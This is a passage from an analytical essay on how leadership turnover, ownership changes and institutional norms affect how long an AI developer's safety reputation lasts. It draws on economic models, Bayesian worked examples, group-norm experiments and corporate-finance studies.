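*Reputation in Markets*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a simplified version of the result, in which the firm's type is redrawn at random with a fixed probability each period. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always makes a high effort, provided that the cost of effort is low enough. If the type is redrawn every period, a good record carries no information about the future, so firms have no reason to build one. If the type is never redrawn, a competent firm with a long run of good results can slack with little risk to its reputation. Customers foresee this, and a good reputation loses its value. Even when firms are restricted to strategies that depend only on their current reputation, as in Wolitzky's analysis, there is a second equilibrium in which firms make no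 effort and customers expect none.

The prospect of a careless successor makes an old safety signal less reliable, which is the usual worry about turnover, but it also gives a capable leader a reason to keep sending new ones. A new chief executive who wants customers' trust should make some costly gesture fairly soon, and observers have reason to be less trusting of one who passes up a clear chance to do so. A founder whom everyone expects to stay for life has less reason to send new signals. However, the competent firm makes an effort in order to earn a higher price, so it would stop if customers no longer paid more for safety.

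Mailath and Samuelson also asked who would buy which reputations. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they can build up. Inept ones prefer to buy a low reputation, or a high one that they then run down. If the same holds for control of AI companies, the developer with the best reputation for safety would be especially attractive to a buyer who means to run that reputation down. Customers could protect themselves by judging the company afresh after a sale, but only if they knew about the sale.

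### How fast a signal loses value

These models show that turnover matters but don't quantify its effect. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can do that. It assumes one leader at a time, who is either careful or careless, and *b* is the observer's probability that the current leader is careful.

Before any signal *b* is 0.3. A careful leader would send the signal, say by delaying a product, with probability 0.8, and a careless one would send it with probability 0.2. After seeing it, the observer should revise *b* by Bayes' rule:

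0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63

Now let there be a 15 percent chance each year that someone replaces the leader, and let the successor be a random draw, careful with probability 0.3. The observer does not learn whether a replacement has happened. Each year's belief *b'* follows from the previous year's:

*b'* = 0.85*b* + 0.15 × 0.3

The excess of *b* over 0.3 starts at 0.33 and shrinks by 15 percent a year. After five years it is 0.33 × 0.85⁵, or about 0.15, which leaves *b* at about 0.45. The signal's half-life, the time the excess takes to halve, is ln 0.5/ln 0.85, or about 4.3 years, whatever the signal's initial strength. Giving up more to send the signal raises the starting excess, but observers should discount it at the same yearly rate.

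Successors are seldom random draws, because somebody chooses them. Suppose that 70 percent of successors are of the same type as the person they replace and the other 30 percent are drawn at random. Only the random appointments then erode the signal, and they occur at a rate of 0.15 × 0.3, or 4.5 percent a year. The effect is exactly the same as cutting turnover from 15 percent to 4.5 percent with all successors drawn at random. The half-life rises to about 15 years, and *b* is still 0.56 after five years.

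How successors are chosen therefore matters as much as how often leaders leave, and outsiders can learn something about the choice. A board that promotes the departing leader's deputy is more likely to preserve the type than a board that hires from another industry or a buyer that installs its own managers. But a process that copies the leader's type preserves carelessness as well as care. If the company had passed up the chance to send the signal, *b* would have fallen to about 0.10. After five years, it would have recovered to 0.21 with random successors but only to 0.14 with 70 percent copying.

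### When care costs leaders their posts

So far careful and careless leaders have been equally likely to lose their jobs. In a competitive market they may not be. Investors can push out a chief executive who keeps delaying products, and a careful executive may resign after losing arguments over budgets. Suppose the yearly chance of replacement is 25 percent for a careful leader and 5 percent for a careless one, with random successors again. A careful leader can be in charge next year in three ways:

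- A careful leader stays. This has probability 0.75*b*.
- A careful leader goes and a careful successor arrives, with probability 0.25*b* × 0.3, or 0.075*b*.
- A careless leader goes and a careful successor arrives, with probability 0.05(1 − *b*) × 0.3, or 0.015 − 0.015*b*.

Adding these together gives

*b'* = 0.015 + 0.81*b*

The constant 0.015 is the probability that a company that starts the year with a careless leader ends it with a careful one. The coefficient 0.81 is the increase in the probability of ending the year with a careful leader when the company also starts with one. A careful leader stays with probability 0.75 and is replaced by another careful leader with probability 0.075. These add up to 0.825, and subtracting 0.015 gives 0.81.

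Starting from 0.63, belief falls to 0.53 after one year and 0.27 after five, which is below the 0.3 the observer held before the signal. Without the signal, belief would have fallen even lower, from 0.3 to 0.16 over the same five years, because the company loses careful leaders faster than careless ones. In the long run *b* settles at 0.015/0.19, or about 0.08, with or without the signal.

A board could instead dismiss careless leaders at 25 percent a year and careful ones at 5 percent. The recursion would then be *b'* = 0.075 + 0.89*b*, and belief would rise slightly after the signal and approach 0.68.

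| Assumption about replacement | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year, random successors | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 15% a year, 70% of successors copy the predecessor's type | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 25% for careful leaders, 5% for careless ones | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 5% for careful leaders, 25% for careless ones | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

A safety signal from a company that punishes caution is therefore a poor guide to its conduct ten years later, even if the leader who sent it was sincere. An observer trying to predict that far ahead should focus less on the leader's motives and more on who can dismiss the leader, and for what reasons.

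### Several senders, visible departures and changes of mind

The calculation has a single sender, but a real delay usually involves a chief executive, a board and a staff, and the effect of turnover depends on how they share power. Suppose a chief executive and a board are each careful with probability 0.3, independently of each other, and the company delays a risky product. If either could have insisted on the delay, it shows only that at least one of them is careful. If the chief executive then leaves and is replaced by a random draw, the chance that the company would delay again is about 71 percent. If both had to agree, the delay shows that both were careful, but the chance of another delay under a new chief executive is only 30 percent. The chance is lower despite the stronger evidence about the original pair because a careless new chief executive could block the delay alone.

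Few formal models let different people within a firm send signals. *Firm reputation and agency* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2025) comes closer to this than the four classic models. In this model, owners choose how to govern their managers, managers decide how to treat customers, and outsiders who can see the governance infer the managers' conduct from it. A company's voting rules and board appointments are then also signals from its owners, regardless of the chief executive's views.

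Observers notice when a chief executive is replaced, and including this in the model makes its forecasts sharper. In the version with 15 percent turnover and random successors, the observer's belief of 0.45 after five years is an average of two cases. There is a 44 percent chance that the original leader is still there, in which case the belief should be 0.63, and a 56 percent chance that someone else is, in which case it should be 0.3. An observer who reads the news knows which case applies and can use that figure instead of the average.

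If careful leaders lose their posts more often than careless ones, a leader's survival is also evidence. If 25 percent of careful leaders and 5 percent of careless ones lose their posts each year, a careful leader has a 24 percent chance of lasting five years and a careless one has a 77 percent chance. The observer who was 63 percent sure that the leader was careful should be only 34 percent sure after learning that the same person is still in charge five years later. A long tenure would instead be reassuring at a company whose board removes careless leaders, so whether it counts for or against a chief executive depends on what the company's directors and investors reward.

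Leaders also change their minds, as Demis Hassabis apparently did about military uses of AI. In the calculation, a change of mind has the same effect as an unseen replacement. If a leader's type has a 5 percent chance of being drawn afresh each year, a signal has a half-life of about 13.5 years even when the observer knows the leader has never left. Adding a 15 percent annual chance of unseen turnover reduces the half-life to about 3.2 years.

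A random redraw is a crude model of how people change. Wolitzky describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's type depends on its own past investments, so a careful firm can become careless through neglect. Whether a firm keeps investing depends on how customers learn about it, and safety probably resembles the case in which they learn mainly from failures. In that case, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing because it has so much to lose from a failure, while a firm whose failure has proved its low quality stops investing for good because it has no reputation left to protect. OpenAI did the opposite of the second firm when it paused training after the Hugging Face attack. Legal and regulatory pressure, which the model leaves out, may be one reason. Customers may also have taken the attack as a bad sign but not as proof of low quality, which would have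 left OpenAI with some reputation to defend.

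## Experiments on groups whose members change

The half-life calculation assumed that a new leader either copies the predecessor or is chosen at random. In experiments on small groups, researchers can replace members one at a time and measure how much the newcomers copy. Other experiments test what outsiders expect after a change of leader, which can differ from what the group does. Customers may lose faith in a company that keeps its safety practices after its founder leaves, or go on trusting one that drops them.

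### A planted norm and its decay

A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because the movement is an illusion, people who estimate its distance rely heavily on what others in the room say. The psychologists Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used this illusion to start a tradition of exaggerated estimates. Their confederates, who posed as ordinary participants, called out estimates of 15 or 16 inches, while people who judged alone said about 4. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one by one with new participants, and kept replacing members after the last confederate had left.

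In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, the estimates fell sharply toward the natural level, although some exaggeration lasted for several generations of newcomers after the final confederate left. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that the strongest version of the planted norm might persist undiminished. Each newcomer tended to give slightly lower estimates than the people already in the room. Starting with three confederates instead of one made little clear difference.

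The planted norm may have been too implausible to last. MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, objected that it allowed almost no variation, whereas natural estimates spread over about 7 inches. They ran their own version with groups of four high school students, who each made 30 estimates per generation. In some groups three confederates gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, and in others 15 to 21 inches. Groups without confederates settled at a median of about 4.5 inches.

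The table gives the share of all estimates that still fell within the planted range. The second column is for the case where the longest-serving member left each time.

| Generation after the last confederate left | Members who had heard a confederate | Moderate norm (9–15 inches) | Extreme norm (15–21 inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 83% | 28% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 74% | 18% |
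| 4 | None | 72% | 5% |
| 8 | None | 27% | 2% |

The moderate norm lasted after the people who began it had left. In the fourth generation, no group member had heard a confederate, yet nearly three-quarters of the estimates stayed within the planted range. By then the extreme norm had almost disappeared. Its median had moved halfway back to the natural level after two replacements, while the moderate norm's median took between six and seven replacements to do so. In the half-life calculation, by contrast, stronger and weaker signals faded at the same yearly rate.

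MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Three of the four members in each generation had also been in the previous one, so the successive figures are not fully independent. The large gap between the two norms is more credible, and it agrees with the fast decay that Jacobs and Campbell found.

### Official positions and awkward procedures

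Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same illusion to test whether a more official setting makes a norm last longer. Some participants heard estimates from a person they took for another volunteer. Others believed that they and the other person were working in a model organization, and in the most official version that person also held a named position. The more official the setting, the more uniformly participants passed the estimates on, the better they maintained them, and the more they resisted a later attempt to change them.

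Her result supports the idea that a firm itself can send a signal. In a later review, Zucker (1987) described institutionalized conduct as rule-like and embedded in formal structures not tied to particular people. A rule that whoever holds a certain post must approve each release fits this description better than a founder's habit of asking hard questions before a launch.

But a title can also make its holder's estimate seem more accurate, and participants had no strong reason to prefer a different number. In a company, people with official standing can change the rules as well as pass them on. Google's AI Principles were about as official as a company promise can be, and its leaders removed the ban on weapons when the market changed.

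An experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) came closer to testing a norm that people have a reason to drop. As MacNeil and Sherif describe it, three men each offered a number from 0 to 10, without talking, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the members one at a time for 11 generations, explaining the group's procedure to every newcomer.

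Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to a simpler one by the fourth generation. Official instruction preserved an arbitrary practice only when the practice was convenient.

### When two firms merge

A sale or merger brings together people with different habits all at once. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) created "firms" of two students who each had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, as manager, described eight of the pictures so that the other could pick them out in the right order. They swapped roles each round, and both earned more if they finished quickly.

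Over 20 rounds, the pairs developed private shorthand. One pair began with a long description of a picture of three people looking at charts on two computers, and ended by calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". The average time to finish fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the last.

The experimenters then merged pairs in 11 sessions, so that a manager from one firm worked with both the old partner and an employee from the other firm. The average time rose to 130 seconds. It was still 61 seconds in the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, compared with 52 in the five rounds before it. Five control groups that had three members from the start learned as quickly as the pairs, so group size does not explain the delay. Weber and Camerer calculated that the merged firm overtook the original firms in the sixth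 round, after counting the saving from no longer needing the fourth worker.

The merger disrupted work even though everyone still earned more by finishing quickly. Safety teams also rely on shorthand, such as calling a failure "serious" or a model "ready". A buyer could keep every written safety rule and sincerely want to maintain the old standard, yet fall short of it because the two staffs understand these words differently.

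Participants also underestimated the difficulty. Before the merger, they forecast an average of 69 seconds for the next ten rounds, even though they had seen both firms' past times. The actual average was 86 seconds, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. Afterward, participants tended to blame one another. Acquired employees rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's at 4.8. A buyer who says that a safety team will carry on as before may therefore be honest but too optimistic.

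The experiment measured speed but not whose vocabulary survived. The manager and one employee always came from the same original pair. Weber and Camerer left open whether a firm's culture could remain intact after all its original employees had left.

### What a safety practice must withstand

A participant who called out 12 inches instead of 5 lost nothing. A manager who inherits a rule that delays risky products may give up revenue every time it applies, and colleagues, investors and competitors will supply reasons to relax it. The complicated procedure in the number game required only some extra thought, yet groups dropped it within four generations. The survival of the moderate light norm therefore probably overstates how long a costly safety practice would last.

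The idea of a natural norm applies to companies. In the dark-room experiments, it was the estimate people gave when nobody had influenced them. In a company, it would be the level of caution a new team would choose given current revenue, competition and law. A practice far from that level needs constant teaching and enforcement to survive. The natural level stayed near 4.5 inches in the experiments, but in a company it changes. Even if the staff stay the same, a rival's success can move it away from an existing safety practice, and stricter liability can move it closer.

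Newcomers to a fast-growing company also meet proportionally fewer experienced colleagues. In MacNeil and Sherif's groups, each newcomer joined three existing members, whereas most of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had worked there for less than two years. MacNeil and Sherif give the example of an old US Army custom by which enlisted men addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Long-serving soldiers taught it to the first wartime recruits with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still used it. The custom declined partly because there were so many recruits, but also because it had no equivalent in civilian life and enlisted men now had a better chance of becoming officers.

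Companies differ from these experimental groups in ways that make their practices more durable than the experiments suggest. A company can hire people who already care about safety, train them for months and dismiss those who ignore its rules, whereas Jacobs and Campbell did not choose newcomers who already believed that the light moved 15 inches. The participants also had no personal attachment to their estimates. MacNeil and Sherif noted that attitudes about politics or religion can last for generations, even after conditions change and the attitudes no longer serve the people who hold them.

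An employee who turned down a better-paid job because they worried about AI may hold a similar conviction. The experiments are a better guide to routines that few people feel strongly about, such as how many tests a model must pass or how fully a team documents a failure. If those routines take effort and nobody enforces them, they are likely to weaken first.

### Whether observers credit the leader or the state

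In international relations, a state that refuses to back down in a crisis can gain a reputation for resolve. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested whether people attach that reputation to the leader or to the state. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans, recruited online, to estimate how likely Country A was to back down in a territorial dispute with Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader or a different one had been in charge then, and whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.

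On average, participants gave A a 35 percent chance of standing firm if it had backed down in earlier crises and an 80 percent chance if it had stood firm, a gap of 45 percentage points. When A had changed leaders since then, the gap was still 35 points, so most of the reputation stayed with the country. The gap was wider when the same leader was still in charge, so reputation attached to the leader as well.

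A group's reputation depended more on its leader when the leader had more control over policy. Keeping the same leader added 16 points to the gap when the leader had very little control and 24 points when the leader had complete control. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of 6 points, so its direction is more certain than its size.

Participants therefore adjusted in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough. Whether a leader stayed still made a difference of 16 points when it should have mattered little because the leader had very little control. A predecessor's conduct moved estimates by 28 points even when leaders had complete control, although it should then reveal much less about the present. Participants could reasonably have assumed that the country's interests had not changed, or that successors tend to resemble their predecessors. They may also have treated the country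 like a single person. The dispute was imaginary, so no actual outcome could show whether their estimates were too high or too low.

A second experiment, in February 2015, replaced the abstract countries with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. A record of standing firm raised participants' average estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 percent. Keeping the same leader added 5 points to this effect under low control and 11 under high control, so the pattern recurred on a smaller scale. Renshon and colleagues also report an effect of 38 points after a change of leader, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 34 points and a larger effect when the leader stayed.

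Later research also suggests that a new leader inherits part of the state's reputation. The survey experiment in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* tested several contextual factors, and only the state's reputation and its interest in the dispute consistently affected judgments of a new leader's resolve. People also judge a country by its leader. An online experiment, *Tell Me Who Is Your Leader* (2018), found that news about a foreign leader's behavior and character changed how people saw that country and its citizens. A chief executive who gives many interviews about safety could affect a company's reputation in the same way, whatever the board and staff think.

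Applied to companies, these results suggest that customers would carry over much of a firm's reputation to a new chief executive, but less of it if they thought the old one had made all the important decisions. This would be sensible only if they knew who had made those decisions. Renshon and colleagues told participants how much control the leader had and paid a bonus to those who remembered such details. They note that their theory applies only where observers can judge a leader's influence precisely enough. An observer who relied on OpenAI's charter in early November 2023 would have overestimated the board's influence and underestimated that of Altman, the staff and Microsoft.

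In a comparable experiment on companies, researchers could describe an AI developer that had delayed a risky product. They would vary whether the chief executive had since left and whether that person or the board had controlled the release. Participants would then estimate the chance of another delay. To test whether these estimates are accurate, researchers would also need forecasts about real companies, made soon after a change of chief executive, and a record of what those companies did next.

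## Statistical studies of new chief executives and new owners

Economists use financial databases to compare what thousands of ordinary companies did before and after a new chief executive arrived. They estimate how much of a company's conduct depends on the person in charge and how much stays with the firm. Most of this research concerns investment, debt and profit, which listed companies have to report. A few studies use measures closer to safety, either ratings of social responsibility or counts of workplace injuries.

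### Managers who change firms

Suppose a company has spent 6 percent of its budget on safety in every year on record, all under the same chief executive. The company might spend 6 percent under anyone, or it might spend 2 percent under someone else, with the current leader adding 4 points. More years of data under the same chief executive would not show which explanation is right. But if the chief executive moves to a second company, and safety spending there rises from 1 percent to 5 while the first company's falls to 2, the extra 4 points appear to have moved with the person.

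Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, applied this reasoning to large American companies. In simplified form, their regression is:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ₜ + *γ*ᵢ + *βX*ᵢₜ + *λ*ₘ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is a policy, such as research spending, at firm *i* in year *t*. The year effect *α*ₜ captures what affected all firms that year, and the firm effect *γ*ᵢ captures the firm's lasting tendencies. *X*ᵢₜ contains firm characteristics that change over time, such as size and cash flow, and *β* measures their influence. The manager fixed effect *λ*ₘ is the part of the policy that follows manager *m* from one firm to another, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

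If a manager works at only one firm throughout the data, *γ*ᵢ and *λ*ₘ always appear together, and the regression can estimate only their sum. Researchers could compare a manager who was there for only part of the period with colleagues who came before or after. Bertrand and Schoar left these managers out of their main analysis because any other changes at the firm in those years would be attributed to the manager.

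Their data ran from 1969 to 1999 and covered about 600 firms and just over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two firms. Only 117 of them moved from one chief executive's job to another. The rest included finance chiefs and heads of divisions. The table gives the adjusted R², the percentage of the variation in a policy that the regression accounts for, corrected for the number of variables.

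| Policy or result | Without manager effects | With chief executives' effects | With all managers' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions per year | 25 | 28 | 36 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65 | 71 | 72 |
| Debt | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Research spending | 78 | 79 | 83 |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46 | 83 | 83 |
| Return on assets | 72 | 74 | 77 |

Research spending is probably the closest of these to a safety budget. Chief executives' effects added only one percentage point to the share of its variation already explained by the firm, the year and the firm's finances, and most of the remaining increase came from other executives. For overheads, by contrast, chief executives' effects raised the explained share from 46 to 83 percent. A safety team that executives think of as overhead may therefore be more exposed to a new leader than one they think of as research.

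Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether a manager's record at the first firm predicted policy at the second. Each extra percentage point of research spending at the first firm was associated with an extra 0.65 of a point at the second, but the figure for capital investment was only 0.05.

### Departures that nobody planned

Boards do not choose managers at random. A board that wants to grow through acquisitions may hire someone known for making them, and the board's plan will then appear in the regression as the manager's effect. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect. They tested whether the new policy came before the new manager by dating each manager's arrival at the second firm three years early. In those three years the firm's policies bore almost no relation to the manager's earlier record, so most of the change came after the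 manager arrived. But they conceded that a board might settle on a new policy and wait for the new manager before carrying it out.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied departures that the company had not chosen. An earlier version, which Small (2011) introduced under the title *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 listed companies from 1990 to 2007. In it, they picked out leaders who left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement, and found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability afterward.

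If leaders have personal styles, some successors will borrow more than their predecessors and others less, so the average change across many companies could be zero even if every leader mattered. The 2013 study therefore tested whether policies changed by unusually large amounts in either direction. They did after departures that the companies had chosen, but not after departures that the companies had not chosen. The changes after chosen departures were larger when a company was likely to have more candidates to pick from.

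Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not carry a style from one employer to the next, and that the standard statistical test for manager effects is unsuitable. One general reason to distrust such tests is that company policies drift. If a firm's debt rises gradually over five years, the manager in charge during those years will seem to explain the increase, even if they had nothing to do with it. Bertrand and Schoar had tried to allow for this by averaging each manager's years at a firm into a single observation, and reported similar results. The method is still used, and Schoar, Yeung and Zuo applied it in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020) to show that managers help to explain why systematic risk, the risk tied to the market as a whole, differs between companies.

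A later study of more deaths supports part of the case that leaders matter. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Fee and colleagues had used 109 deaths and had not separated the sudden ones. After sudden deaths, which remove leaders by chance, average profitability barely changed, as in the earlier study, but the spread was unusually wide because some companies did much better and others much worse. Sales growth, dividends and cash holdings also changed by unusual amounts. After deaths that followed an illness, the spread in performance was normal.

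An illness gives the board time to prepare. Among illnesses in the sample with a known start, the median length was 137 days, which may be long enough to find a similar successor. But Jenter and colleagues caution that a leader's illness can disrupt a company, so the comparison between sudden and expected deaths is hard to interpret.

Founders stood out. In the four days around a founder's sudden death, the company's share price fell by an average of 5.9 percent if the founder was young and rose by an average of 7.0 percent if the founder was old. Investors evidently thought that founders affected their companies' value, though often for the worse.

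The evidence that managers take their style with them to their next employer is now weak. There is stronger evidence that some companies change when they lose a leader, although it concerns performance more than policy. Everyone agrees that companies change after their boards choose a new leader.

Hospital stays offer another near-random test, because they remove a leader temporarily without anyone picking a replacement. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies. INSEAD, where Bennedsen taught, describes the companies as small and medium-sized. A chief executive's ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average. Investment and growth fell too. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager was in hospital.

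Poor results might have made the leaders ill, or leaders might have put off treatment until business was slow. But the findings held when Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and then with the deadliest diseases, for which few people would postpone treatment.

The hospital study shows how much a company loses when its leader is away, but not whether another leader would want something different. A chief executive may be essential to a company's profits but have little influence on how it tests its products. A comparable study of safety would examine whether the company still applied its usual checks to releases, just as strictly, while the chief executive was absent.

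### Boards that already want a different policy

Directors often dismiss a chief executive because they have decided to change the firm's policy. The new chief executive and the new policy then arrive together, so the data alone cannot show whether the policy came from the directors or the new chief executive.

OpenAI's board appointed Emmett Shear in November 2023 after it dismissed Sam Altman. If Shear had stayed and slowed the company's work, a regression would have shown a large chief executive effect for him. But the directors chose him and might have appointed someone similar if he had refused the job, so any later safety signal would arguably have come from the board.

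Fee and colleagues' results fit this account. They suggest that leaders' styles do have an effect after a chosen departure, but that the board foresees it when it makes the appointment. The absence of large changes after deaths and retirements could mean that leaders matter little to the policies in question, or that boards content with the old leader look for a successor who will continue those policies. Either way, the policy continues as long as the board still wants it, so the distinction matters little for predicting a company's conduct.

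The reason for a departure should therefore affect how much trust remains afterward. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) estimates that about 33 percent of the chief executives who left large and medium-sized American companies between 2017 and 2025 were forced out, and 39.8 percent of those who left in 2025. The estimate relies on a scoring system because companies seldom admit that they dismissed a chief executive.

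The half-life calculation for a safety signal can take this into account. Suppose again that 15 percent of leaders leave each year. A third of those are forced out, and their successors are random draws. The other two-thirds leave willingly or die, and 90 percent of their successors are of the same type as their predecessors. The signal then erodes at 0.15 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1), or 6 percent a year, which gives a half-life of about 11 years. Forced departures account for five-sixths of the erosion. The 90 percent figure is invented, but forced departures will account for most of the erosion whenever boards that were content with a leader are good at finding a similar successor.

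Successors to dismissed leaders may not be chosen at random either. Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017), in *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, found that chief executives whose companies spent heavily on social responsibility were more likely to be dismissed when financial results were poor and less likely when they were good. If safety spending works the same way, a careful leader is fairly secure while revenue is growing but more likely to be dismissed than a careless one once it falls. The board would then presumably look for a successor with other priorities.

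*Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which directors whom shareholders cannot control may keep a bad chief executive too long, but can also resist shareholders who want to dismiss a good one for poor reasons. Both outcomes are possible at OpenAI, where the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors.

### Social responsibility scores

*CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2019) attributed 59 percent of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores to the chief executive and 23 percent to the firm. A 2016 working-paper version put the chief executive's share at 63 percent.

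Taken at face value, Davidson and colleagues' result would mean that a company's apparent conscience mostly reflects its chief executive. The share of variation they attributed to chief executives is far larger than the few points that chief executives usually added in Bertrand and Schoar's table, partly because the two studies measured different things. Bertrand and Schoar counted only what managers added after firm effects had explained as much as they could, whereas Davidson and colleagues divided the variation between managers and firms. The same objection about boards also applies here, since directors who want a better public image may hire a chief executive who will provide it.

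Davidson and colleagues had some evidence about the leaders that did not come from the companies. They classed chief executives as materialistic if they owned relatively expensive luxury goods. These executives' companies had lower scores, with fewer strengths and more weaknesses, and the 2016 version adds that scores declined as a leader's materialism increased. Personal purchases are a useful clue to leaders' preferences because no board or public relations department chooses them. But the link between materialism and scores is only a correlation, and a taste for expensive houses is quite different from indifference to risk.

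The scores themselves are a bigger problem. They typically count strengths and weaknesses under headings such as community, diversity, employee relations, human rights and the environment. Charitable giving is a large part of what companies do as corporate social responsibility. Davidson (2016), in a summary of the project, put philanthropy by the world's 500 largest companies at more than $15 billion a year. An AI developer could raise its score by giving to schools and buying renewable power while cutting the time it spent testing models. Raters also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a new chief executive who publishes more reports can appear to have changed the company's conduct.

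Philanthropy and disclosure are also easy for one person to change. A leader can start a donation program within weeks, but making a factory or a testing process safer takes the cooperation of many people. The 59 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much a company's safety practice depends on its chief executive. Toxic chemical emissions would be a better measure, since companies can't reduce them by publishing a policy. Economists have begun to apply Bertrand and Schoar's method to emissions data.

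A leader's contract can also produce conduct that looks like a personal disposition. *Horizon to Sustainability* (2024) finds that companies score better on social responsibility when their chief executives wait longer for their pay, especially at companies with more reputation to lose. A successor on the same terms would have the same incentive. However, boards that care about the long term may both write longer contracts and hire more patient people, so the contracts may not be the cause of the higher scores.

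### Workplace injuries after buyouts

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplace safety improved at listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. Private equity firms typically buy companies with a good deal of borrowed money and plan to sell them at a profit within several years, so critics expect them to save on maintenance, training and supervision at the workers' expense. Cohn told the trade publication Buyouts, in *Take-privates may make companies safer*, that the researchers were "a little surprised" by the result.

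The study used injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Its main sample had 395 workplaces belonging to 114 companies that were bought out. It matched each workplace with up to five others in the same industry, of similar size, that had not been through a buyout. It then compared injuries in the four years before the buyout with those in the four years after, and subtracted the change at the matched workplaces from the change at the bought-out ones. This removes lasting differences between workplaces and trends that affected the whole industry.

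Before the buyouts, the acquired workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterward the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11 to 15 percent. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, when the comparison ended. The delay would be expected if new procedures take time to work.

Under new owners, government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations, and the chance of a serious violation fell by 22 to 29 percent from its earlier level. The drop in recorded injuries might reflect only a change in the company's bookkeeping, but that would not explain the drop in violations, because inspectors write their own reports.

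The decline in injuries was, if anything, smaller when the company also replaced its chief executive, and it was unrelated to the arrival of a new board chair. A more safety-minded leader is therefore unlikely to explain it. In interviews, executives described closer monitoring, more detailed operating data and renewed attention to routine work. Some said the new owners accepted lower earnings for a year or two while these changes took effect. On this evidence, the improvement came from the owners and the systems they put in place, and a company could have kept it through a later change of leader.

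The owners did not need a safety disposition to want fewer injuries, though. Injuries stop production, bring fines and lawsuits, and make workers harder to keep. Cohn and colleagues calculated from earlier research that a fall in injuries of this size would accompany a 1.2 to 1.6 percent rise in a company's value. An owner who cared only about the sale price therefore had a reason to prevent injuries, just as each successive owner of a good name in Kreps's model has a reason to protect it. That reason is weaker for an AI developer if most of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither its employees nor its customers.

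The average across 114 companies can also hide some that became more dangerous. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), a campaign group, examined Packers Sanitation, a cleaning company that the investment firm Blackstone bought in May 2018. Federal safety officials had since investigated at least four amputations and three deaths among its workers. Because this count starts at the purchase, it does not show whether the company was safer before.

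Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. They also found that injuries fell less where debt rose more, but could not establish this firmly. Buyers may also favor companies where safety and efficiency are easy to improve.

The same question arises when employees become owners. In a brief, Rutgers (2024) estimated that employee stock ownership plans were associated with a safety benefit about as large as that of a labor union. Because safer companies might be more likely to adopt a plan, the researchers also compared workplaces before and after adoption. This comparison removes permanent differences between companies, but companies that were already becoming safer when they adopted a plan would still distort the result.

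### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The leader of an AI developer should matter more than the leader of an average listed company, for several reasons. In the Danish study, a chief executive's absence did more damage in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated employees and in firms where a few people held most of the power. In the study of sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of 4.0 percent at companies that had gone public within the previous six years and rose by 0.7 percent at older ones. Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* gives a theoretical reason to expect large differences between leaders in complex businesses. Managers there have little attention and give it to what they already understand, so small differences in expertise grow into large differences in what the firm does. A chief executive who began as a safety researcher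 might notice a worrying test result that one from sales would leave to others.

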